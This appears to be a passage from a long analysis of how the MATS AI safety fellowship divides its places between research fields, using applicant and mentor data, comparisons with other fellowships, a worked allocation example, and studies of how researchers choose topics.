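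These interests also come from a later and much larger pool of applicants. According to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the program received 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, nearly three times as many as for the previous winter. The people who applied in 2023 may have had different priorities.

Acceptance rates would be more useful if MATS had published them by field. For winter 2023-24, the retrospective gives only the range across mentors, from 2.6% to 33%. If, for example, interpretability mentors had accepted 5% of their applicants and evaluations mentors 25%, a programme that followed applicants' wishes would have given interpretability more places. The opposite pattern would suggest that MATS had created more interpretability places than applicants' interest justified.

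Even acceptance rates by field would need careful interpretation, because mentors have different standards. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because none of the applications was good enough. That case also shows that applicants can limit how much research a field produces, since a place at MATS leads to no research unless a suitable person wants the place.

### Why applicants' choices depend on the mentors

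Applicants to MATS in winter 2023-24 chose between named mentors. In *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, MATS advised them to read the mentors' descriptions and research agendas first. Their applications therefore showed which of the available mentors they preferred. Someone who wanted to work in a field with no mentors had to choose the nearest alternative or not apply.

Suppose that 100 people want to work on governance and 100 on interpretability, but a programme has ten interpretability mentors and none in governance. If half of the governance group do not apply and the other half apply to interpretability mentors, the programme receives 150 applications, all for interpretability. Its staff could reasonably conclude that applicants want to work on interpretability, although half of the original 200 people would have preferred governance.

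Mentors can also influence applicants long before a round opens. Nanda's public guide and application task, for example, gave people the means and a reason to practise mechanistic interpretability. Someone who spent months preparing for his stream would truthfully list interpretability as their main interest. Few other mentors had produced so much material for beginners, so beginners had fewer ways to become applicants in those mentors' fields.

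Applicants can also affect how many places each mentor gets. A mentor who expects many strong applicants has a reason to ask for more places, and the MATS executive has a reason to grant them, because it assigns places according to the value another fellow would add. If interpretability attracted unusually good applicants, part of what looks like mentor supply was a response to demand. The retrospective does not compare applicant quality between fields, so the size of this effect is unknown.

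A discussion under the retrospective began with a survey in which fellows said they most wanted to meet Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI at a career fair. Kidd pointed out that these companies had leading teams in the subjects most fellows were working on. Akash, a commenter who worked in AI policy, replied that MATS had chosen both the mentors and the fellows, so the fellows' interests were "not an immutable characteristic of the world". Akash argued that with different mentors, the programme would have attracted and selected people with different interests.

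Kidd accepted part of this. He had already suggested that fellows might want to continue their research agenda because they had passed a demanding selection process to work on it. That is a good reason not to treat what fellows say after selection as evidence of what applicants wanted before it. But he also thought that MATS mostly attracted people who were heading for technical careers anyway, and that it could not find enough governance mentors to change direction quickly. He may well be right about technical careers in general, but someone set on technical work could still choose evaluations or control over interpretability.

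Some applicants also have no fixed preference for a programme to satisfy or override when they apply, because they discover what they want by trying it. Jay Bailey did Nanda's training in winter 2022-23 but didn't win a place in the main programme. Bailey said afterwards that the training had helped settle whether mechanistic interpretability was worth pursuing long term.

### What applicants chose in 2026

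By summer 2026, MATS had a central application process and enough data to compare fields. It analysed the results that May (MATS, 2026). The 2,203 applicants first chose one or more tracks, and chose individual streams only after MATS had screened them.

Asking about tracks first should make the answers depend less on particular mentors, but the tracks were too broad to measure interest in interpretability. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 people chose the empirical track, which included interpretability, evaluations and control. Theory attracted 687, policy and strategy 445, and technical governance 373. Many people chose more than one track. MATS kept the two steps for its next cohort, according to its *Autumn 2026* page. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant describes choosing both the empirical and theory tracks, and thought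 this was typical of people interested in technical research.

The later choice of streams is more informative. The table uses figures from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. Mentors ranked the applicants they were willing to take, so the last column gives the proportion of a field's applicants who were ranked by mentors in at least one of its streams.

| Field | Streams | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
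|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |

Interpretability attracted almost as many applicants as control and oversight, although it had five fewer streams, and its applicants were the least likely to be accepted. If anything, interpretability had too few places for the people who wanted them. These figures exclude Nanda's stream, which had its own selection process and would have added both applicants and places.

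High standards may explain some of the difference in success. Mathematical ability strongly predicted which applicants the interpretability streams ranked, but made little difference in the evaluations streams. Many of the 604 may have liked interpretability but lacked the mathematics for it.

Demand in 2026 may also differ from demand in winter 2023-24. By 2026, MATS had spent two years trying to reduce interpretability's share, and the reduction could have left more applicants competing for each place. Interpretability could therefore have had too few places for its applicants in 2026 but more than enough in winter 2023-24.

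Applicants' flexibility probably does carry over. Adding up the three fields gives 1,930 applicants, but only 1,059 people chose streams at this stage, so many must have applied in more than one field. (MATS gives 804 in another part of the analysis, so the total is uncertain, and it counted one stream under both interpretability and control.) MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* shows that 594 of the 1,059 applied to at least six streams and 302 to more than ten. There were only eight interpretability streams in the comparison, plus Nanda's, so anyone who applied to more than ten must have applied outside the field.

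When people would be happy in several fields, neither supply nor demand alone decides what they work on. They rule out the subjects they don't want, and the offers they receive determine which of the rest they study. A programme can then change its mix of research topics considerably by changing its mentors, without giving many fellows a topic they dislike.

Fellows did not always get their favourite stream. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* covers the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026. Forty joined their first choice and another 26 their second or third. A further 24 accepted a stream they had ranked fourth or lower rather than go without a place, and 18 joined one they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a ranking. It is unclear how many changed fields, since a fellow's first and fourth choices could be in the same field.

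## Why were mentors in some fields harder to find than in others?

According to Ryan Kidd, MATS could have changed what its fellows studied by choosing different mentors, but it had very few people to choose from in 2023. In a discussion under MATS's summer 2023 retrospective, one reader complained that the cohort did too much work on evaluations, demonstrations and mechanistic interpretability at the expense of more speculative research, and thought half as much might be about right. Kidd defended the balance. He also wrote that, despite a broad call for mentors, MATS had received only about two offers that it did not accept, though he acknowledged that better outreach might have found more people.

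Ten of that summer's 15 mentors had also mentored the previous winter. MATS therefore had roughly seven new people to consider, and took five.

In both the summer and winter retrospectives, MATS called mentor time its main constraint, but it also said it was short of money. Most mentors in winter 2023-24 wanted more fellows than MATS could fund, so money limited the number of fellows in fields that had mentors. But governance had no mentors, so more money would not have created any places there.

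### The search for governance mentors

Kidd described the search in a comment on the winter retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. He was replying to Akash, who thought MATS was moving towards governance too slowly.

The search began in winter 2022-23, when MATS supported Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were known for their work on AI strategy and governance. MATS, then called SERI MATS, named Ngo as a mentor when it invited applications. Both declined to take fellows beyond the initial training phase. MATS also offered support to several other governance researchers that winter.

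For summer 2023, MATS approached seven hand-picked people, some of them recommended by Akash. Only one was interested. This may have been Kokotajlo, since SERI MATS listed him as a mentor in its call for applicants that summer. But he is missing from the final list of 15, so MATS may have gained no mentor from the effort. It tried again for the following winter, with little success, according to Kidd.

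MATS then widened the search. Before its two 2024-25 cohorts, it wrote to 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security and asked them to tell their colleagues. Seven more people expressed interest. In the retrospective, MATS promised at least two mentors in technical governance for summer 2024. Soon after, Kidd counted four governance mentors in his comment, or six including two who worked mainly on value alignment (giving AI systems the right values).

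The rate of positive responses about doubled, from one of seven people to seven of 25, but some of the later seven may have heard about MATS from a colleague, so the real improvement could be smaller. MATS also approached more than three times as many people, which probably made a large difference by itself. Kidd said that MATS had enough money for its summer plans and was considering a larger move into governance, but was limited by the number of available mentors.

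Some people at MATS did work useful to policymakers despite the lack of governance mentors. Kidd pointed to tests of dangerous capabilities by Owain Evans and Beth Barnes, and to Jeffrey Ladish's demonstrations of what AI models could do. Fellows could produce evidence for policy under a technical mentor, but they had far less chance to learn how to design a law or an international agreement.

### Why governance researchers said no

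Kidd suggested two reasons. The first was that other fellowships were already making good use of the people MATS wanted. He named programmes at RAND, an American think tank, and at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, two AI governance research organisations. He also named Horizon, which prepares people for policy careers, and the ERA fellowship.

GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* describes a three-month programme with its own supervisors, held in the same season as the MATS cohort. A GovAI researcher who wanted to work with someone junior could do so there. If MATS had persuaded that researcher to mentor for it instead, it would have gained a governance mentor, but the field might not have produced any more governance research.

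Kidd's second reason was that some researchers might not want to be associated with MATS. The programme had "alignment" in its name and close ties to two overlapping communities in Berkeley: the rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning and have long worried about AI, and the longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. Someone who advises governments might prefer to keep their distance from both. MATS was considering ways to support such people without requiring them to affiliate with these communities.

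The cases of Ngo and Kokotajlo help test these explanations. In autumn 2023, Constellation announced the Astra Fellowship, which would run that winter at its Berkeley office. In a comment on the announcement, Kidd recommended Astra to people interested in governance, because it had Ngo and Kokotajlo as advisers while MATS had no governance mentors. Kokotajlo later supervised fellows there. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* quotes two of them, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who began working with him on the scenario that became *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how advanced AI might develop.

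Kokotajlo was therefore willing to mentor, at least by 2024. Astra was also an AI safety programme in Berkeley, so an aversion to that community can hardly explain why he chose it. Competition from other programmes is a better explanation in his case, although his circumstances may also have changed since he turned down MATS fellows. The aversion may still apply to some of the researchers MATS approached from outside the community, but Kidd offered it only as a possibility and did not say what reasons they had given.

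Akash agreed that governance mentors might be harder to find for some of Kidd's reasons, but noted that ERA was devoting two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. A programme that focused on governance could evidently find mentors. Kidd replied that if ERA disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's mentors. Both arguments seem right. The mentors existed, but other programmes had already taken them on by the time MATS looked for them.

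### What mentoring costs and what it offers

Nearly all the mentors MATS surveyed in winter 2023-24 said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects. When asked what they would have done if they had not mentored at all, 74% said they would have spent more time on projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. The other 26% said they would have spent some of the time on projects they had no room for during the programme.

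Rocket and colleagues estimated that mentors' time was worth an average of $690 an hour to them. They asked mentors how large a grant would have been worth as much as their research manager's help, then compared the answers with the hours mentors said the help had saved. At that rate, the median fellow's two hours a week of mentor time would be worth nearly $14,000 over ten weeks, more than the $12,000 stipend that MATS had advertised for the fellow. The estimate is very rough, because research managers did more for mentors than save them time.

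Mentors also had to choose their fellows. MATS had bought programming tests to help, but only enough for 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one. One mentor, who knew an applicant personally, scored everyone on a spreadsheet to avoid favouritism, which took a lot of time for little benefit.

In return, most mentors got roughly what they had hoped for. The benefits they mentioned most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, and advancing AI safety in general or their own projects. The main disappointment was that far fewer mentors said MATS had advanced their particular agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues attributed this to first-time mentors, who were in the majority that winter and expected more than a fellow could do in ten weeks.

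Some mentors gained a great deal from mentoring. One credited an earlier cohort with a line of research on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist, found someone to hire for her research agenda. Kidd noted that safety teams at AI companies could watch a fellow work for up to six and a half months before deciding whether to offer them a job.

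These rewards probably differ between fields. An interpretability researcher can give a fellow experiments to run and may get a paper out of it. Someone who spends the week advising officials may have much less work to hand over. This could help explain why governance mentors were scarce, but the survey cannot confirm it. MATS questioned only people who had agreed to mentor, so it learned nothing from those who decided mentoring was not worth the effort. It also reported all mentors' answers together instead of separating them by field, and there were so few mentors that one person's answer could move a result by about five percentage points.

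### When two programmes wanted the same mentors

Astra was due to start in Berkeley on 8 January 2024, the same day as the main phase of MATS, and to run about two weeks longer. Constellation planned for about 20 Astra fellows and later set the same stipend as MATS. It said the main differences between the two programmes were its advisers and its office.

Before either programme began, Kidd wrote that Evan Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Owain Evans would mentor in both. Shlegeris, Perez and Evans were the three who later dropped out of MATS. They seem to have left late, because one version of *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* still named them after MATS had finalised its selection.

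Shlegeris mentored at Astra. Aryan Bhatt, a fellow in its first cohort, describes working closely with him there and credits the fellowship with leading to his job at Redwood Research, where he now runs a team. It is unclear whether Perez and Evans also supervised Astra fellows that winter. None of the three seems to have fallen out with MATS. Shlegeris gave two seminars for the winter cohort and Evans gave one, while Perez had spent part of the autumn trying out research management with MATS staff. Supervising a group of fellows takes much more time than giving a seminar, because they need attention every week for months. The most plausible explanation is that Shlegeris had time for only one programme and chose Astra, and something similar may have happened with the other two.

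Location may have mattered too. In summer 2023, most MATS fellows worked in an office next to Constellation, which made visits easy for researchers based there. That winter, MATS moved to Lighthaven, a former inn. One mentor complained of having to meet fellows on a couch in a public area, and another got more done at Constellation. Astra's fellows would have been in the same building as researchers who already worked at Constellation.

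The competition affected some fields more than others. According to Kidd's comparison, Astra had mentors in governance, AI ethics and broad questions about how AI will develop. Astra also had staff from ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It was therefore attracting people in the subjects MATS most needed if it wanted a smaller share of its cohort to work on interpretability. If Astra also drew away all three mentors who left, it may have raised that share by about five percentage points.

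The effect on new researchers overall was smaller, because people who might have joined MATS to work on control or governance could do so at Astra. If Astra had filled its 20 places and none of those fellows had worked on interpretability, the share of fellows working on it across the two programmes would have been 28 of 83, or 34%. One reader of Astra's list thought that many of its advisers worked on interpretability or evaluations, so the true share that winter was probably between 34% and the 44% at MATS.

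### Fields with few researchers to ask

In the same discussion of Astra's advisers, readers noticed that nobody on the list worked on agent foundations, the theory of agents. One reader named John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski as examples of suitable advisers, but added that there were very few such researchers and that they might not be able to advise anyone.

MATS had lost Wentworth as a mentor after summer 2023. Agent foundations was also losing people as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned towards governance, and Kidd named five researchers whose more experimental work in the field he would have liked to see continue at the institute. One of them, Vivek Hebbar, had been a MATS mentor that summer. MATS could hope to recruit governance mentors from other programmes, but it would have needed to help create new mentors in agent foundations.

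Interpretability was already producing new mentors. Jesse Hoogland had been a MATS fellow before he mentored for the programme in winter 2023-24, when MATS was only about two years old. A field that can turn a fellow into a mentor so quickly has a large advantage when a programme is accepting nearly everyone who offers to mentor.

### Is mentor time still the limit?

By 2026, MATS no longer lacked people who wanted to mentor. It accepted about a quarter of mentor applicants for its winter cohort, so its statements from 2023 and 2024 that mentors were scarce are out of date.

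The time each mentor can give may still be limited. The numbers MATS announced for summer 2026 work out to 1.2 fellows per mentor, compared with four in summer 2023. MATS has grown mainly by adding mentors rather than by asking each one to supervise more people. This would make sense if mentors had little time to spare, but MATS might also prefer small groups for other reasons. The megastream, which has dozens of researchers, also makes the overall ratio lower than the ratio in an ordinary stream.

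Governance mentors are easier to find than they were. Constellation listed 24 Astra mentors for the cohort that began in January 2026, and at least nine came from the governance organisations RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Safe AI Forum. In 2024, Kidd had named RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy as competitors for governance mentors. Their staff can evidently mentor for other programmes that suit them, and at least some are comfortable doing so at an AI safety office in Berkeley. The field has probably also gained experienced people. For example, Michael Chen worked with the evaluations organisation METR during Astra's first cohort and joined its policy team straight afterwards.

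Control has started to produce its own mentors as well. Bhatt was a fellow under Shlegeris in early 2024, and two years later both were on Astra's list of mentors. In mid-2026, five of the 11 mentors Constellation listed for Astra's experimental research worked at Redwood. That is a strong supply for a young field, but it depends heavily on one organisation.

Programmes still want many of the same people. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 podcast interview with Kidd, names Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood as a MATS mentor, and he was also on Astra's list a few months later. AI companies have started their own safety fellowships, which could have taken their researchers away from other programmes. Constellation has avoided some of this competition by helping to run those fellowships. Three of the 11 mentors on its list, two from OpenAI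 and one from Anthropic, take part through their employer's fellowship.

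## Would it be better to assign fellows by research priority?

In summer 2023, MATS accepted nearly everyone who applied to mentor, so it could hardly have filled its places according to research priorities. By 2026 it was turning away about three quarters of mentor applicants, so it can now do this, at least in fields with several good candidates. How much it would gain from doing so depends on how quickly extra fellows in one field become less useful, and on how well anyone can judge which fields matter most.

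### Three ways to divide the places

In its strictest form, supply-driven allocation gives every field the same fraction of the places its mentors request. If a programme can fund half of all the places requested, each field gets half of what its mentors requested.

Strict priority-driven allocation sets a target number of fellows for each field and leaves places empty in fields where the programme can't find enough mentors.

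A programme can also use a mixed rule, in which it decides how much it values work in each field but chooses only among the mentors who applied and gives none of them more fellows than they want. Ryan Kidd of MATS described what amounts to this rule in 2024, when he said the programme had based its plans for that summer on both the available mentors and its research priorities.

The mixed rule differs from supply-driven allocation only when places are scarce. A programme that can fund every fellow its mentors want will have the same cohort under either rule, unless it chooses to leave money unspent.

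In winter 2023-24, the MATS executive assigned places one at a time, based on the value of adding another fellow. This method can produce the best possible mix, but only if the executive lowers its estimates as a research field fills up, and not just as one mentor's group grows. Otherwise it could give ten interpretability mentors two fellows each without considering whether the field needed twenty. Rocket and colleagues considered overlap between agendas when choosing mentors, but they described assigning places mentor by mentor.

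### An invented example

In an invented example, a programme has 10 places, and mentors in interpretability, evaluations and governance ask for 12, 6 and 2 fellows respectively. Supply-driven allocation gives the three fields 6, 3 and 1 places.

To compare this with other splits, suppose that the fields matter equally and that the value of the work in each one grows as the square root of its number of fellows. Four fellows are then worth twice as much as one, and nine are worth three times as much. This is a simple way to represent a field in which the first fellows take the most promising problems. The value of the cohort is:

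**√(interpretability fellows) + √(evaluations fellows) + √(governance fellows)**

The supply-driven split is worth 2.45 + 1.73 + 1, or about 5.18. The best split within the mentors' limits is 4, 4 and 2, which is worth 2 + 2 + 1.41, or about 5.41. Most of the improvement comes from governance, because a second governance fellow adds 0.41 to the total, while a sixth interpretability fellow adds only 0.21.

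The whole improvement is about 4.5%, and it depends on the assumption that each extra fellow in a field adds less than the one before. If the tenth fellow in a field were as valuable as the first, every split between equally important fields would be worth the same.

The example also assumes that supervision is equally good everywhere. If supervision outside interpretability is worth only 80% as much, the best split becomes 5, 3 and 2. One place moves back from evaluations to interpretability, and governance keeps both of its places. Governance would drop to one place only if its supervision were worth about half as much as interpretability's.

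In this example, governance can have at most two places because its mentors don't want more than two fellows. If supervision is equally good in all fields, the programme can work out the value of a new governance mentor by recalculating with a higher limit. The programme still has 10 places in total, so each extra governance fellow means one fewer in another field.

| Most fellows that governance mentors will take | Best split (interpretability, evaluations, governance) | Value | Gain from the last increase |
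|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 4.47 | |
| 1 | 5, 4, 1 | 5.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 5.41 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 5.46 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 4 | 5.46 | 0 |

A mentor who can take one fellow adds a lot of value in a field with no mentors, and very little in a field that already has places for two fellows. MATS had no governance mentors in winter 2023-24, which corresponds to the table's first row. The square root probably exaggerates the value of the first fellow, because it rises most steeply from zero. But any rule with diminishing returns will favour searching harder for a field's first mentor than for its third.

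Once a field has some mentors, the programme may gain more by dividing its existing places better than by recruiting another mentor. In the example, changing the split from 6, 3 and 1 to 4, 4 and 2 adds 0.23. Recruiting someone to supervise a third governance fellow adds about a fifth as much and probably takes more work.

### The case for following the mentors

Good supervision is scarce, and 38% of MATS fellows in winter 2023-24 named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme. A programme that fills a priority field with weak mentors could waste fellows' time and put some of them off the field. This is a reason to judge mentors by their quality, which the mixed rule allows, but it doesn't justify giving each field a fixed fraction of the fellows its mentors ask for. In the example, supervision that was a fifth less valuable changed the best split by only one place.

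The mixed rule also lets mentors, who know their own projects best, choose their fellows and set their own limits. But a mentor's request isn't a judgment about how fellows should be divided between fields. Interpretability mentors may ask for 12 fellows because they have more experiments to hand over or enjoy mentoring more, without believing that their field deserves six times as many as governance.

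The objection that nobody knows the right priorities is harder to answer. Suppose the programme in the example treats the fields as equal when work in interpretability is actually worth twice as much. Its split of 4, 4 and 2 would then be worth 7.41, while the supply-driven split would be worth 7.63. The programme would lose about 3% by acting on its mistake, but would gain 4.5% if it were right. A programme with little idea of which fields matter more therefore can't expect much benefit from strong priorities.

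However, a programme that follows supply is acting roughly as if it had decided that interpretability was twice as important as each of the other fields. If interpretability were worth that much, the best split would be 6, 2 and 2, which gives it exactly the six places it gets under the supply-driven rule. Someone unsure which field matters most would have more reason to spread the places evenly, so that the programme doesn't depend on one field turning out well. Rocket and colleagues gave a similar reason for wanting a diverse set of research bets.

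Supply could still be a good guide if more important fields had more mentors. Researchers have some freedom to choose their subject, and many people in AI safety care a lot about choosing well. If many of them chose interpretability, they may have known something about its importance that a fellowship's staff did not.

Science funders face the same problem. In the United States, they leave much of the choice of topics to scientists, who propose ideas for other scientists to judge. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an article by an economist at Harvard Business School, explains that funders do this because scientists should know most about which ideas are promising. But it adds that scientists also compete for prestige and to publish first, so they may not prefer the research that society needs most.

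Prestige seems to affect which subjects grow. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi studied more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, comparing those associated with a prize to similar topics without one. The prizewinning topics gained 37% more new researchers and 47% more star scientists. Some prizes may have gone to topics that were about to grow anyway, and a prize can also draw attention to work that deserves it. Still, the size of the difference suggests that researchers are influenced by what other people value as well as by their own view of a topic's merits. The number of mentors in a field is therefore some evidence of its value, but not strong evidence, especially soon after an exciting result has attracted many people at once.

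### Steering a small field

Rocket and colleagues feared that MATS could steer the field by accident. If all of a cohort's roughly 60 fellows joined the field's roughly 500 technical researchers and stayed, they would make up about 11% of the new total.

Changing the agenda mix has a much smaller effect. If MATS had cut interpretability's share of the winter 2023-24 cohort from 44% to 35%, about six of the 63 fellows would have worked on something else. Six people are about 1% of a field of 560. With two cohorts a year, the difference would be a little under two percentage points a year, or less if some fellows leave the field or change subject.

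So one cohort can't transform AI safety as a whole, but six people could make a large difference to a small area such as the theory of agents, where MATS had trouble finding anyone to ask. The changes also accumulate, so five years of the same imbalance in a programme of this size could move the whole field by several points, even if each cohort looked reasonable on its own.

Mentors are mostly people whom AI companies, universities and research organisations have already hired, so the supply of mentors partly reflects what employers wanted a few years earlier. If fellows then become mentors in their own field, the programme will repeat the pattern. Suppose one in ten fellows from every field eventually mentors. The winter cohort would then produce about three new mentors in interpretability and one in evaluations, and a programme that allocated places by mentor supply would divide later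 places in a similar ratio.

This mechanism preserves an imbalance but does not make it worse. Interpretability's share would grow only if its fellows became mentors more often or more quickly than others, or later asked for more fellows each. A new field can also break the pattern, as AI control began to do once it produced its own mentors. But a new field starts with few mentors, so it also starts with few places if places are allocated strictly by mentor supply. To help the field grow, a programme would have to grant its mentors a larger fraction of the places they request than it grants other mentors.

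### What Akash, Kidd and Nanda argued

In 2024, the discussion of the career fair in the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues was also about whether MATS should steer its fellows. Akash, the commenter from AI policy, suspected that most fellows could do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR or in new projects than at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Akash also argued that MATS shaped its fellows' interests by choosing the mentors and the fellows. If so, those interests could not justify the programme's choices.

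Akash argued for a different mix of fellows based on which employers were short of people. Leading AI companies are popular and can pay well, so they can find technical researchers without much help, while governments find it harder. In Akash's view, training one more person for policy work would therefore add more than training one more for a company. If free to choose, Akash would have moved MATS close to the ERA fellowship's mix, with about two thirds of fellows in governance and technical governance.

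Kidd replied that MATS had too few governance mentors to do this, and asked what would happen to governance fellows afterwards:

- Were there enough jobs for people who were already skilled in machine learning and well suited to experiments?
- Did employers want newcomers with technical training, or would they give most roles to experienced policy researchers?
- Were existing programmes already training enough people for the main research organisations?

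He also defended sending people to AI companies. He thought MATS had given the companies' safety teams a stronger set of candidates, which probably led them to hire more people in total.

Neel Nanda, who noted in the discussion that he was biased because he worked at DeepMind, thought the fellows' preferences made sense. He reasoned that the 44% working on interpretability would look to Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI because few other places did that research, apart from Apollo Research and some universities. He also expected people early in their careers to learn engineering better at a large company, and was sceptical of inexperienced researchers starting their own organisations.

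Nanda's reply explains why someone trained in interpretability might want to work at Anthropic, but not why so many fellows had trained in interpretability, which was Akash's question. Akash pointed this out, arguing that the mentors and the selection process gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance.

Kidd's point about the shortage of mentors is convincing for governance but less so for evaluations and control. MATS already had mentors in both, and most mentors in the cohort wanted more fellows than they got. That winter, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it fund about 18 more people. It could have used more of those places for fields other than interpretability without recruiting more mentors.

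Akash was right that MATS could have produced a cohort with different interests, but this does not show that a different cohort would have done more good. It would have done so only if governance organisations had hired the additional people and got more from them than AI companies would have. Kidd asked the right questions about this, but nobody in the discussion answered them with figures.

Another commenter thought the people available to MATS were already heavily skewed towards those who would work at AI companies, partly because funders had favoured the kind of research that companies can do. If so, a programme can change its own mix, but it has to work against the influence of funders and employers.

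### How far students take on their supervisors' topics

Akash's argument matters more if fellows keep the interests they pick up from a mentor. There is much more evidence about this from universities than from fellowships, but a doctorate takes years, so it should influence a researcher more than a fellowship of ten or twelve weeks.

*Research independence* (2024) examines 42,630 doctoral theses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics defended in France between 2004 and 2013. A neural network turned the summary of each thesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for 295,596 papers by the supervisors. The study then found the supervisor's paper most similar to each thesis, and counted the student as more independent if the similarity was lower.

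Two students of the same professor show how the measure works. One built a mathematical model of how marine organisms grow on boats and oil platforms, and the professor's most similar paper was about inflatable tubes. The two documents' similarity was 0.85, which is low on this scale because even documents from different disciplines score about 0.7. The other student modelled the buckling of pressurised tubes and scored 0.94 against the same paper.

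Most students wrote theses that resembled their supervisor's work, while a smaller group wrote theses that differed from it to varying degrees. Theses also became closer to supervisors' research over the ten years. Students tended to be less independent when their supervisors had more publications, citations or co-authors. This is partly a result of the method, because a supervisor with more papers is more likely to have one that resembles the thesis.

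The study doesn't show whether supervisors changed what students wanted to do or students chose supervisors who shared their interests. Both probably happen. *Diversifying history*, a study of history dissertations, mentions that advisers can shape a discipline through both the students they attract and the topics they recommend. It gives good evidence of some sorting between students and advisers. In the 1990s, women made up about 63% of women advisers' students, compared with 35% of men's.

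If mentors mainly attract people who already share their interests, changing the mentors changes who joins the fellowship, and the people it turns away may do similar work elsewhere. The fellowship has a larger effect on the field if mentors change people's interests. Akash's claim covered both effects, because MATS chose the fellows as well as the mentors.

Research on careers gives mixed evidence about whether supervisors' topics pass to the next generation of supervisors. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that trainees in the life sciences whose publications were more similar to their mentors' were more likely to go on to train a student or postdoc of their own. The topics favored by past hiring could therefore persist, because future mentors would tend to be those who had moved least from their own mentors' work.

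The French results point slightly the other way. *Research independence* counted students as having an academic career if they published from an academic institution within five years of the doctoral period, as 49% did. The quarter of students closest to their supervisor were about three percentage points less likely to have one than the rest. Among those who stayed in academia, the more independent published more papers but received fewer citations. The two studies measure different things, and publishing a paper is much easier than training someone. Together, they make it plausible that topics persist through supervision, but they don't show that someone has to copy their supervisor to succeed.

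*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship* also found that trainees with two mentors were more likely to continue in research when the mentors' publications differed. A fellowship could similarly pair a mentor in a crowded field with one in a neglected field. This would give some fellows a way into the neglected field even if its only mentor had little time. The paper's finding is only a correlation, however, and people who can combine two subjects may be unusually able.

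### Can money change what researchers study?

A programme that sets research priorities may have too few mentors who work on them. It could then offer researchers in other fields money, fellows or prestige to change subject. Evidence from American medical research suggests that persuading established scientists to do this is expensive.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied grant competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health sets aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatment for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

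He then estimated how much extra money it would take to draw a scientist to a less familiar topic, based on who applied to each competition, how much it offered, and how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work. A scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, on a measure of how much a new project differs from their earlier ones. That is more than the agency pays under any of its common types of grant.

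Familiarity with the topic mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's short summary of the study, reports that scientists whose work was in the top 1% for similarity to the topic were by far the most likely to apply. Being in that group had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The dollar figures do not apply to AI safety. A biomedical scientist may run a laboratory with specialised staff and equipment, while an AI safety researcher can change subject with little more than a computer and some months of reading. But familiarity with a subject probably matters in AI safety too, so a programme that wants governance mentors should expect most of them to come from people already working on governance or something close to it.

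Targeted funding can still be worth the extra cost. Myers also estimated that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than offset the additional expense. A fellowship that announced a priority might likewise attract some strong mentors who would not have responded to a general call.

Fellows are much cheaper to move than mentors. Myers knew of no research grant whose sole purpose was to help scientists change their focus, but a fellowship does something very similar for people early in their careers. In winter 2023-24, 21% of MATS fellows said they would otherwise most likely have been working at a technology company on something other than AI alignment. When MATS asked former fellows for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, the average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have taken part for nothing. These people had already decided to take part,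 so they were easier to persuade than most, but the amounts are still far below $4 million.

Research priorities are most useful when a programme decides how many fellows each existing mentor gets, because fellows can often still choose between fields. Trying to change what mentors study is likely to cost more and achieve less. In a field with no mentors, the programme could start with researchers in neighbouring subjects. For example, someone who already tests AI models for regulators could supervise a project on how to write the rules.

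## How do other fellowships settle their research topics?

ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, works in almost the opposite order from MATS. It admits fellows first, helps them settle on a project, and then looks for a mentor who knows the subject. It also decides in advance which fields it will cover and roughly how many fellows each will have.

Akash said that two thirds of ERA's places in 2024 would go to governance and technical governance. ERA's lists of fellows support this, and the share has barely changed since.

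### Fellows first, mentors last

ERA began in 2021 and at first covered several threats to humanity, including nuclear war, climate change and biological dangers. It narrowed its fellowship to AI in 2024. Fellows in the next cohort, which starts in January 2027, will receive £10,000 for ten weeks of research.

Applicants to ERA spend about two hours on short essays. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, staff interview roughly the top 20% and then hold a second, shorter interview with the people they like best. Staff look for clear reasoning and honesty about uncertainty, and don't require research experience. Mentors cannot pick their own fellows, because ERA matches fellows with mentors only after making offers.

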